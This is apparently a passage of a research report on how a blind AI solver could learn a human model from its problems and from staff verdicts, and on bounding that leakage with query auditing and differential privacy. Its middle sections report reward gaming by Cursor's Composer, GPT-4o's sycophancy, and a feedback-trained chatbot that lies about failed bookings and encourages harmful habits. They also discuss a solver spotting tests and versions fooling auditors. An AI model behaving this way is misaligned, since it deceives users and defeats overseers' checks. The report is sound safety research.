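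Human and machine authors differ even in computer-checked proofs. A proof that cites a lemma five times is shorter than one that repeats the lemma's argument five times. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much of the available shortening authors achieve. It was 73 per cent in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have written in the proof language Lean, and 31 per cent in AI-written proofs. Excluding proofs that call on automatic tools, the figures were 86 and 55 per cent. These are averages over large collections, so they don't show how reliably anyone could classify a single proof as human or machine, let alone attribute it to a particular mathematician. The difference matters to an institute that sends the solver its own lemmas or half-finished arguments along with a problem.

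Most queries are statements to prove. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the statements people choose differ enormously from valid statements in general, because people work where nested definitions make long arguments short. They measured the length of each item in Mathlib as written, and again after replacing every term by its definition until only primitive symbols remained. The written length is about the same however many layers of definitions lie beneath an item, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

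To interpret this, Aksenov and colleagues compared two simple models of mathematics as strings of symbols, in which a definition is a short name for a longer string. In the first model, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a few names can shorten a string greatly. For example, a string of 999 ones is just the number 999, which takes only 27 symbols to write with names for ten and a hundred. In the second model, order matters, so there are far more different strings. Names then shorten the hardest strings by at most a constant factor, unless the number of names grows exponentially, or nearly so, with the length of the strings. Mathlib's measurements fit only the first model. They conclude that as length increases, the number of statements in human mathematics grows only polynomially, while the number of valid statements grows exponentially.

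There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100 over two symbols, but only 101 if order is ignored. Suppose human mathematics were a set of 101 statements among 2¹⁰⁰ valid ones. A single problem from that set would then give a solver about 93 bits of evidence that the sender was choosing from the set rather than at random from all valid statements. The real proportion is unknown, but if Aksenov and colleagues are even roughly right, a solver could tell almost at once that its problems were not chosen at random.

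It is less clear that this would teach a solver about people. Aksenov and colleagues compared Mathlib with their two models, not with a sample of random theorems. Mathlib is also an edited library, so some of its regularity may come from its editors. More importantly, any reasoner with limited memory has a reason to prefer mathematics that compresses well. Ota and colleagues' theorem-finding agent was never given human mathematics, and it also keeps general theorems as lemmas. A solver might therefore conclude only that its problems come from something with limits like its own. People's choices among compressible problems would reveal more about people in particular, but nobody in this literature has measured those choices.

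Developers could also reveal this information before the first query. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that AI agents exploring mathematics should seek out areas that compress well, since these are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable. Aksenov and colleagues want to use compression to measure how interesting a theorem is, and so direct automated reasoning towards the mathematics people value. This is sensible for most systems, but a solver trained that way would start with a rough guide to what people find interesting, and its designers meant to keep that information from it.

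### When the observer is the model itself

In the experiments by Desai and colleagues, the model both received the text and made the inference, as a solver would. They also tested whether the ability to recognise people goes with the ability to predict them. They gave Opus 5.5 the names of Reddit users, had it write two comments in each user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user for at least one comment in 74 of the 166 cases where it knew the account and could identify its real comments, and in none of the 149 where it could do neither. A program, not a human reader, judged these imitations, but they suggest that the knowledge a model uses to identify someone can also help it predict what that person would write, which would make that knowledge part of a human model.

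Familiarity ratings are an easy way to find such knowledge. In random pairs of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 could identify and one that it couldn't, the identifiable account had the higher rating 89 per cent of the time. The number of posts in the past year was less accurate, at 78 per cent. But the method relies on asking about people by name, in a language the model shares with the tester. It wouldn't work for a solver that has learned the habits of whatever sends it a certain sort of problem, without any name attached to the sender. Testers would have to examine the solver's internals, or check whether it predicts the next problem better than the mathematics alone would allow.

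Language models can sometimes also recognise that their users are running a test. In the reasoning it writes before answering, a model may note that a task looks like an evaluation. Its training text included descriptions of evaluations, and a blind solver's did not. But test problems are often recognisable because they have known answers and tidy numbers, arrive in batches, and recur each time the developers build a new version. If a program can sort short conversations by author without being told who the authors are, a solver with enough memory might separate test problems from working ones without any concept of a test. Its behaviour on test problems would then be poor evidence about its behaviour on working ones. To guard against this, testers could take their problems from the institute's ordinary work and send them through the same software at the same times of day.

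## What accepting and rejecting answers reveals

The experiments in the last section mostly used what people had asked. An AI can also learn about people from what they do with its answers. This information is the easiest to count, because a verdict on an answer usually has only a few possible values.

### Bits in a verdict

If staff accept or reject each answer, each verdict carries at most the entropy of the acceptance rate, which is 1 bit if they accept 50 per cent of answers and 0.47 bits if they accept 10 per cent. At the 10 per cent rate, ten verdicts a day can carry 4.7 bits, or about 1,170 bits in a year of 250 working days. Each rejection carries 0.15 bits and each acceptance 3.3 bits.

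If the solver returns eight answers and staff pick one, their choice can convey up to 3 bits of information. If they can also refuse all eight, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, but only if all nine outcomes are equally likely. If staff refuse everything half the time and otherwise choose evenly, the figure is 2.5 bits. An edit can convey far more, because each of the 300 links in the institute's chain can be changed to any of nineteen other kinds. That makes 5,700 possible single changes, so one change can convey up to 12.5 bits.

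Some of these bits may have nothing to do with people. The information a verdict gives about people is at most the entropy that remains in the verdict once the problem and the answer are known. No entropy remains when a program checks a proof, but most of it could remain if a mathematician often rejects correct proofs as ugly.

### How far selection moves the answers

Developers sometimes retrain a system only on the answers that people kept. Suppose the solver produces eight independent answers to a problem and staff keep the one they rank highest, a procedure known as best-of-n selection. The kept answers will differ statistically from the solver's usual output. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

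D = Σ k(y) log₂ [k(y)/p(y)],

where p(y) is the chance that the solver produces answer y on a single try, and k(y) is the chance that y is the answer staff keep. It is the average evidence, in bits, that one kept answer provides that somebody selected it.

Many papers gave the divergence for best-of-n selection as ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For n = 8, this gives 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper limit and can be far from the true value. In their counterexample, a system has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With eight tries, the better answer is selected 255 times in 256, and the divergence is 0.96 bits. As n increases, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is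 nearly exact when the system is unlikely to repeat an answer within n tries, as with most long answers.

The figure of 1.74 bits is well below the 3 bits in the choice itself because someone who sees only the winner of eight answers has to guess what the other seven were. On average, a kept answer can also reveal at most 1.74 bits about the staff's ranking, whatever the observer believed beforehand. Deleting the rejected answers before retraining therefore lowers the maximum leak per problem by about two-fifths.

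### From choices to preferences

To learn about preferences from choices, an observer has to assume something about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a score r. The probability that someone picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)].

Suppose staff choose short proofs over medium ones three times in four, and medium ones over long ones two times in three. Odds of 3 to 1 mean the scores of short and medium proofs differ by ln 3, or 1.10. Odds of 2 to 1 mean the scores of medium and long proofs differ by ln 2, or 0.69. The scores of short and long proofs therefore differ by 1.79, so the model predicts that staff would choose a short proof over a long one with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time, even if they have never compared the two.

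People choose inconsistently, so a single choice reveals less than it could. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that staff favour short proofs over medium ones by 3 to 1, or medium over short by the same odds. One choice raises the probability of the hypothesis it supports to 75 per cent, which gives the observer 0.19 bits of information out of a possible 1. More choices add evidence, and after ten, eight of them for short proofs, the odds that staff favour short proofs are 3⁶ to 1, or 729 to 1.

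*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the model to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. It treats any response a person gives a robot as a choice from a set of options, which is often unstated. The person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is how much the person values what the robot does as a result, and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. If someone switches the robot off, the unstated alternative was to let it continue, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stand still. The type of response is also informative, since a person who switches the robot off has chosen not to correct it.

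By the same reasoning, staff who discard an answer they could have edited probably thought it beyond repair. But the observer has to guess what options they had, and can guess wrong. Staff who send a problem a second time may have disliked the first answer or lost the file.

Clicking on a video and continuing to watch it are ways of accepting an answer, since the viewer could have picked something else or left. *OneRec-V2*, a video recommender, first learned from a separate model that scored its recommendations and later from what users did. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), learning from users raised watch time by 0.61 per cent in a live test, while learning from the scoring model raised it by 0.54 per cent.

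The way people arrange things is also evidence of their preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that inferred preferences from a single state of a room, without watching anyone act. Its algorithm works out what people with different preferences would have done beforehand, and how likely each would have been to leave the room as it is. An intact vase in the middle of a room that people cross suggests that they avoid breaking vases. Two apples in a basket were enough for the robot to infer that it should pick more. But it failed to protect a vase far from the route people took, because they would have left that vase intact whether or not they cared about it.

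The algorithm needed a model of how the simulated world worked to tell which features of the room people had caused. A blind solver has no such model of rooms, but it can use its knowledge of mathematics instead. If staff send it a half-finished design, it can compare the design with others that meet the same stated constraints, and any consistent difference is evidence of what somebody wanted. The institute revealed its choice of shape in much the same way when it followed up about the chain.

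### Why approval is easier to learn than preference

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone can't establish this. The paper splits a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. Staff who keep short proofs may prefer short proofs and choose well, or they may prefer long proofs and choose as badly as possible. In Jeon and colleagues' version of the model, reversing the sign of every score and of β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

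Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what the person wants. An explanation in which the person wants the opposite and always plans backwards is hardly any longer than the original. An even simpler one is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that just produces the observed behaviour. The observer therefore needs an assumption about human rationality that observation can't supply. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, but a blind solver would have no particular reason to share them.

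This is a serious obstacle for an AI that is supposed to work out what people want and provide it. It does much less to protect an audit, because Armstrong and Mindermann start with an observer who can already predict everything the person will do, and show that even this observer can't infer what the person wants from that behaviour. *Thoughts on Human Models* similarly distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures, such as approval, by which they judge. To fool its auditors, an AI only needs to predict what they will approve. It could be wrong about why staff like short proofs and still know which proof they will accept.

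An observer may quickly learn to predict which answers staff will accept. If staff follow one of 1,024 equally likely rules and accept 10 per cent of answers, the observer needs at least 22 verdicts to identify the rule. The institute would supply that many by its third day.

Even crude predictors seem to be useful. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a filter that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot used in 2022. The filter scored each possible suggestion from eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. The inputs they mention would not explain why a programmer preferred one piece of code to another.

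### When verdicts train the system

Jackson and colleagues work on Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next change. They train it by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

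0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it is worth showing only if p is above 25 per cent. To do well, the model must in effect judge whether p is that high. Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns to represent this internally, although they never trained it to state the number. The version they released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher.

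Cursor now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way, and by March 2026 it could release a new version every five hours. In live tests, the edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. But in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways in which the model gamed its reward. On tasks it was likely to fail, it learned to issue a broken command, because the developers discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Both tricks exploited the developers' rules for turning behaviour into rewards, so training on users' verdicts can evidently teach a system about the company that processes them as well as the people who give them.

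A high acceptance rate can also be a poor goal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on the suggestions that individual Copilot subscribers accept or modify, unless they opt out.

Chatbot users give feedback less often. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive one, so although each reaction carries about 10 bits of information, the average per message is 0.011 bits. They trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions. When they applied it to ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the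 changes in reaction rates among real users. They then trained a chatbot partly to raise the score, which increased Love reactions by up to 28 per cent. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and when they overdid the training, its replies kept ending with "Bye! Sending Love!"

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

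It is unclear to what extent feedback creates sycophancy or only amplifies it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. This matters for a blind solver, which would have no human flattery in its training data and would have to learn what pleases people solely from which answers they accept or reject.

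In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

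In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit or desire. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. In its written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which might have reassured overseers who read it.

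These users were language models, and the chatbot had a description of each user's character that helped it tell them apart. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model generally has no information about who will rate it and can learn only what works on raters on average. A solver might have this information, because a problem's notation or subject can show which mathematician sent it, and the sender will probably judge the answer. Removing those clues would make it harder for the solver to learn each mathematician's weaknesses, though it could still learn the ones they share.

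### Who receives the verdict

A solver that sees whether its answer was accepted, perhaps in the text of the next problem, can use that verdict immediately. If developers erase its working memory after each run, it loses the verdict then. Until then, it can adapt to verdicts and give answers that test what people will accept. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) proves that even an AI assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to withhold information, so that the person's next choice reveals a preference. That reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer. It also doesn't apply to a solver that isn't trying to serve anyone's preferences.

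A solver trained on verdicts may never see them. The training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the effects persist after each run. Besides informing the solver, training pushes it towards answers that staff accept. Cursor's reward shows how that pressure can favour an internal estimate of approval, which is a human model.

Developers can also use the verdicts only to choose among finished versions of the solver. No verdict enters the solver's input or training, but some information still reaches the solver because the verdicts determine which version the developers keep. A choice among eight versions can carry 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight answers.

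### Choosing among versions

This pressure towards fooling auditors is what Kumar and Garrabrant call outer-loop optimisation. They claim it is weaker than the pressure from a human model because it acts less often.

Judging by Meta's figures, training on feedback can use far more information than selecting among versions. Meta trained its Love predictor on a million examples, 10 per cent of which had a reaction, so their labels could carry up to 469,000 bits. If Meta had used human verdicts only to approve or block each of the ten versions, those decisions could have carried at most 10 bits.

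Selection also can't favour a trait that none of the candidates has, and choosing among k versions makes any trait at most k times as common. If one version in 1,000 fools the auditors, and such a version always looks best to them, picking the best-looking of eight produces a fooling version about 0.8 per cent of the time. If one in eight fools them, this happens 66 per cent of the time. The effect of the outer loop therefore depends on how often the candidates would fool people anyway. Selecting among versions seems safer with a blind solver, which would fool people only by accident, than with a system that has a human model, which might do so regularly.

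OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o is only weak evidence against the claim. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because its other evaluations looked good and users liked it in an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that A/B testing encourages sycophancy just as training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does. But those ratings had already shaped the model before the A/B test. The test failed to remove a fault that training had probably produced, so we can't learn much from it about how strongly selection alone would encourage sycophancy.

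The claim is weakest when developers select often. If they pick the best of eight versions every week and build the next eight from the winner, a year of choices can carry 156 bits of information, and the effects compound as they do in animal breeding. Han and colleagues' predictor of approval makes frequent selection easier because it can score a new version on 10,000 prompts without showing users any answers. They recommend using it, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Developers who used it to compare thousands of versions would put almost as much pressure on the system as training does.

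Developers rarely just choose between versions. Kumar and Garrabrant's operators also rebuild the system, and someone who rewrites part of a solver after seeing what went wrong can put far more than 3 bits of human judgement into the new version. Counting versions limits the leak only if developers produce the candidates without using earlier verdicts, for example by repeating the same training from different random starting points.

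They can also keep some auditors out of the selection. If one panel chooses the version and another audits it, the choice favours flaws that the second panel misses only to the extent that the two panels share blind spots. Mathematicians trained in the same field probably share many.

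## Setting a limit on total disclosure: query auditing and differential privacy

Any of these channels may leak a little each day, so an institute that wants a guarantee needs a disclosure budget, which is a limit, fixed in advance, on total leakage over all queries. People who ran statistical databases, which hold confidential records such as a hospital's and release only totals and averages, faced a similar problem. Their answers leaked information about the records to whoever was asking, whereas an institute's questions leak information about the asker to the solver. In both cases the danger comes from many queries taken together. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton warned in *Secure Databases* that users might compromise a database by asking several questions and drawing inferences from the answers.

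### Trackers

Refusing questions about very small groups does not keep individual records private. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why, using the invented records of twelve college employees. The database gives the total salary of any group of two to ten people. Without the upper limit, anyone could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other eleven from the total for all twelve.

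Suppose an outsider knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to find her salary. The database rejects a query about female professors of computer science because only one person fits. But it answers two other queries, which show that the five women earn $90,000 in total and that the four who are not professors of computer science earn $75,000 in total. The outsider can subtract the second figure from the first to find that Dodd earns $15,000.

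A tracker is a description that lets someone learn about a forbidden group by asking about permitted ones. The tracker in this example works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for every group that is too small to ask about directly. "Men" is one, because there are seven of them. The outsider asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female professor of computer science ($119,000), then of everyone who is either a woman or a female professor of computer science ($90,000). These totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the $194,000 that all the staff earn leaves Dodd's salary, again $15,000. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have general trackers, and that strict size limits would make a database useless without protecting its records.

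The same subtraction works on a series of queries. A solver that remembers the institute's two chain problems can compare them to find which link somebody decided to change, although neither problem mentions a change.

### When a refusal informs

The next idea was a program, called an auditor, that refuses a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's value. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, shows the flaw with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three people each have a secret number. Someone asks for the sum, and the auditor allows the answer, 15. The same person then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would not reveal who had which number, so the auditor would have allowed it. The auditor refuses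 only if the largest is exactly 5, which means all three numbers are 5, so the refusal itself reveals them.

Kenthapadi, in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, found that attackers could use some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. The thesis proposes simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer using only the new query, the earlier queries and the earlier answers. The asker has the same information and could have predicted a refusal, so learns nothing from it. But the auditor has to refuse if any data that fit the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. After giving the sum of three numbers, it would never give the largest, even if the numbers were 1, 2 and 12.

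This rule is even stricter for a query stream. Suppose the institute's software withholds any problem that, together with earlier ones, would identify the project. A database auditor can safely read a new query because the asker wrote it, but the solver hasn't seen the new problem, so software that reads it before deciding is using information the solver doesn't have. If numbered lemmas jump from 6 to 8, the gap suggests that lemma 7 would have given something away. To avoid this, the software can look only at what it has already sent, and can decide only whether to send anything more.

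### Reconstruction from noisy answers

A database can instead add a random error to every answer. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Nissim showed that modest errors give little protection. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else about them. The attacker asks how many people in every possible group have the disease, and each answer is wrong by less than αn, where α is a fraction such as 5 per cent. The attacker then picks any list of guesses about who has the disease that fits every answer to within αn. That list is wrong about at most 4αn people.

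With 100 people and errors below 5, the list is wrong about at most 20 of them. A list that was wrong about more than 20 would either miss more than 10 people who have the disease or include more than 10 who don't. In the first case, the attacker asked about exactly the people it missed. The true count for that group is more than 10, but the list implies a count of 0. No answer can be within 5 of both, so the attacker would have ruled the list out. The second case works the same way.

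This attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions. A faster one takes a number of random questions proportional to n, and recovers nearly every bit if the errors are well below √n. Larger errors stop the faster attack but don't guarantee privacy. For example, a database that answers from a random half of its records makes errors that large, but may still expose everyone in that half.

Cohen and colleagues say this discovery led directly to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. After the US Census Bureau demonstrated a large reconstruction attack in 2018, it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

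### What epsilon means

Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

When δ is zero, no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one database as under its neighbour. An output therefore gives at most log₂ e^ε, or 1.44ε, bits of evidence for one over the other. An observer who starts with even odds can become at most 50.25 per cent sure which database is real if ε is 0.01, and 73 per cent sure if ε is 1. A positive δ allows a small chance that an output gives more evidence than this.

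To release a count with ε = 0.01, a database can add a random error, up or down, with an average size of 100 people. This matters little in a census of millions, but it obscures a count of twenty.

Differential privacy suits a solver of unknown ability because no later calculation on the output can weaken the guarantee, however powerful the observer, and because the guarantee assumes nothing about what the observer already knows. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) considers a less demanding standard that describes the observer's prior knowledge of the database as a probability distribution. Even for a solver that starts out ignorant, somebody would have to specify that distribution. The paper leaves repeated queries in this setting to further research.

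### Adding up epsilon

Basic composition, the simplest rule for a series of queries, adds up their values of ε. If each of 1,000 queries has ε = 0.01, the total is 10. At that level, an observer who started at even odds could become 99.995 per cent sure, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

Advanced composition takes account of the fact that the evidence from separate queries partly cancels out. Some outputs point towards one database and some towards its neighbour, so the total behaves like a random walk and grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. For k queries with the same ε and no δ of their own, the total is

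ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is the chance of failure that the institute will accept for the whole series. With δ at one in a million, the first term is 1.66 and the second 0.10, which makes 1.76. The observer with even odds can now become only about 85 per cent sure. For fewer than about thirty queries at these settings, basic composition gives the lower total.

A slightly tighter version in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives 1.71. Murtagh and Vadhan found that the best possible bound was typically 30 to 40 per cent lower than the advanced formula's. For these 1,000 queries, the best bound is about 1.4. They also proved that when the queries have different values of ε, there is almost certainly no efficient way to calculate the best bound exactly, though their algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

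Organisations that publish useful data often accept much higher totals. The US Census Bureau set ε at 19.61 for the redistricting tables it released after the 2020 census. Taken alone, that figure would allow an output to be about 330 million times as likely under one database as under its neighbour. The actual protection is probably much better than this worst case, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

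### Filters and odometers

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, pointed out that these formulas require someone to fix the number of queries and their values of ε in advance. Analysts rarely work like that. For example, one might keep asking until an answer crosses some threshold, without knowing beforehand how many queries that will take. The institute's staff can't plan their queries in advance either, because they read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

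Rogers and colleagues proposed two ways to track the total privacy loss from a series of queries. A privacy filter is given a budget at the start and, except with a small probability, halts the series before the loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no budget but gives an upper limit on the loss so far after every query. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) notes that only the filter guarantees differential privacy in advance. An institute that wants a disclosure budget therefore needs a filter, because an odometer can only track the loss.

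Rogers and colleagues proved that putting the values of ε used so far into the formula works for basic composition but not for advanced composition. Their own filter had worse constants than the advanced formula. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later introduced filters that match that formula exactly.

Modern systems often account for privacy loss more precisely by tracking each query's full privacy loss distribution instead of reducing it to a single ε. But Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that a widely used filter of this kind can exceed its (ε, δ) budget if an adversary chooses each query's privacy loss after seeing earlier outputs. The damage is limited because the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only very slowly with the number of rounds.

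A filter might use less of its privacy budget if it takes the actual outputs into account. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) prove that in some cases such a filter allows arbitrarily more releases than one based only on which procedures are running. But when it stops then depends on the outputs, so stopping can leak information, just as a refusal can. Taylor and colleagues show that some natural stopping rules fail for this reason. The safest choice for an institute is probably a filter that adds up ε values fixed for each type of query, even though its budget runs out sooner.

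### What counts as a neighbouring stream

The natural unit to protect in a hospital database is a patient, but a query stream has no obvious unit. Two streams could count as neighbours if they differ in one query, in all the queries of one project, or in every query one institution ever sends.

The choice matters because protection weakens as the unit grows. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) observe in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* that if two databases are d changes apart, the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises from e^ε to e^(dε). If software randomises each query separately, the institute can use advanced composition instead, with δ again at one in a million. The table assumes ε = 0.01 for each query. Its last column uses the smaller total to show how sure an observer who starts at even odds could become about which of two streams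 was real.

| What differs | Queries | ε by adding | ε by advanced composition | Observer's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.01 | – | 50.25% |
| One project | 1,000 | 10 | 1.76 | 85% |
| One institution over ten years | 25,000 | 250 | 10.8 | 99.998% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first row to an institute that cares about the second. Hiding one query does little to hide a project that 999 other queries also point to. To give the whole project an ε of 0.01, the software would have to limit each query to an ε of about 0.00006, even with advanced composition.

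### From epsilon to bits

Alvim and colleagues also convert ε into min-entropy leakage, the growth in an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Suppose that a secret has v possible values, and that changing it from any one value to any other counts as a single change. If the procedure is ε-differentially private, the leakage is at most

log₂ [v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)].

For one of 1,024 equally likely projects and ε = 10, the limit is 9.93 bits out of 10, which would let the observer name the project 96 per cent of the time. With ε = 1.76, it is 2.5 bits, and the observer is right at most about once in 176 tries. The formula is for δ = 0, but allowing for a δ of one in a million adds less than a thousandth of a bit here. Better accounting lowers the limit without changing what the solver sees. Both limits are valid for the same 1,000 queries, so the institute can rely on the lower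 one.

The bound is u times as large for a whole database of u people, or for a stream of u queries if the unit is one query. If each query takes one of 64 forms and ε = 0.01, an observer gains at most 0.014 bits about any particular query and at most 14 bits about a stream of 1,000. That is a small share of the 6,000 bits the stream could hold, but more than the one bit needed for a yes-or-no fact about the people who sent it.

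### Individuals and general facts

This gap between the single record and the whole is deliberate. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, describes the problem as revealing accurate statistics about a group while preserving its members' privacy. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives the example of a database showing that women in some country live five years longer than men. Like the table of Lithuanian women's heights, this finding reveals something even about people who are not in the database, and a health ministry would want to know it. Alvim and colleagues likewise want to treat global information as public and information about each participant as private.

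The designers of a blind solver want nearly the opposite. They may not mind if the solver works out that somebody sent a particular problem on a Tuesday afternoon, but they don't want it to learn that whatever sends the problems rests at night, tires of long proofs or approves of confident answers, because such facts make up a human model.

A small calculation shows how the solver can still learn such a fact. Suppose each problem is labelled "day" or "night" according to when it arrived, and software flips labels at random so that each has ε = 0.1. A label is then correct only 52.5 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the problems really come by day, 52 per cent of the labels will read "day". Over 10,000 problems, or 1,000 days at ten a day, an excess that large would occur only about three times in 100,000 if problems were equally likely to come by day or night. The solver can therefore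 be confident that most of its problems come by day, even though each label reveals very little about when its own problem arrived.

A smaller ε would delay the discovery. At ε = 0.01, the solver would need a million problems to reach the same confidence, which is 400 years of the institute's work. So differential privacy limits what the solver can learn about general facts if the unit is small, the noise is heavy and the stream is short. But a solver that served a thousand institutions with similar habits would see a million problems in under five months, and it could look for many patterns at once.

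The guarantee could in principle cover general facts about people directly. Two streams would then count as neighbouring if people sent one and something quite unlike people sent the other, and the solver would have to receive nearly the same thing from both. This requirement is noninterference with a small allowance for error, and no useful stream could meet it.

### The wrong problem

There is also a practical obstacle to adding noise. An analyst can usually still use an average that is slightly off, but a theorem with one symbol changed at random is a different theorem, and may be trivial or false.

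Alvim and colleagues give an example in which a nearly right answer is useless. Someone asks which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, and the database must answer with ε = 0.69, which lets the probability of an answer differ by up to a factor of two. The best possible procedure names the right city two times in seven and each wrong city one time in seven.

The same mathematics applies to problems. If the institute's software chooses among 64 standard forms and must keep ε at 0.01 for each query, it can send the intended form at most 1.6 per cent of the time. To send the intended form 90 per cent of the time, it would need an ε of 6.3, which would use more than half of a total budget of 10 on one query. Staff cannot solve this by resubmitting a problem until the software sends the intended form. That would take 63 attempts on average, and stopping at the first success would reveal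 the real problem, because it would always be the last in its batch.

Random changes do less harm when they affect features that aren't part of the mathematics. The solver's answer is just as correct if a problem arrives late or if the software shuffles the order of independent problems. Noise can also limit how much a single verdict alters the solver in retraining. But hiding the timing of a problem can require long delays. To hide when in an eight-hour day a problem was ready, the software could release it earlier or later by a random amount, averaging eight hours with ε = 1 and 800 hours, or about a month, with ε = 0.01. Since the software can't send a problem before someone has written it, the smaller ε would also require holding every problem back for several months to leave room for the earlier shifts.

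## Batching, fixed schedules, shuffling and decoy problems

Randomly altering a theorem can ruin it, but the institute can change when it sends the theorem, and what it sends alongside, without affecting the answer. Some of these measures remove a channel completely, while others only obscure information that an observer can recover after seeing enough problems.

### Batches on a timetable

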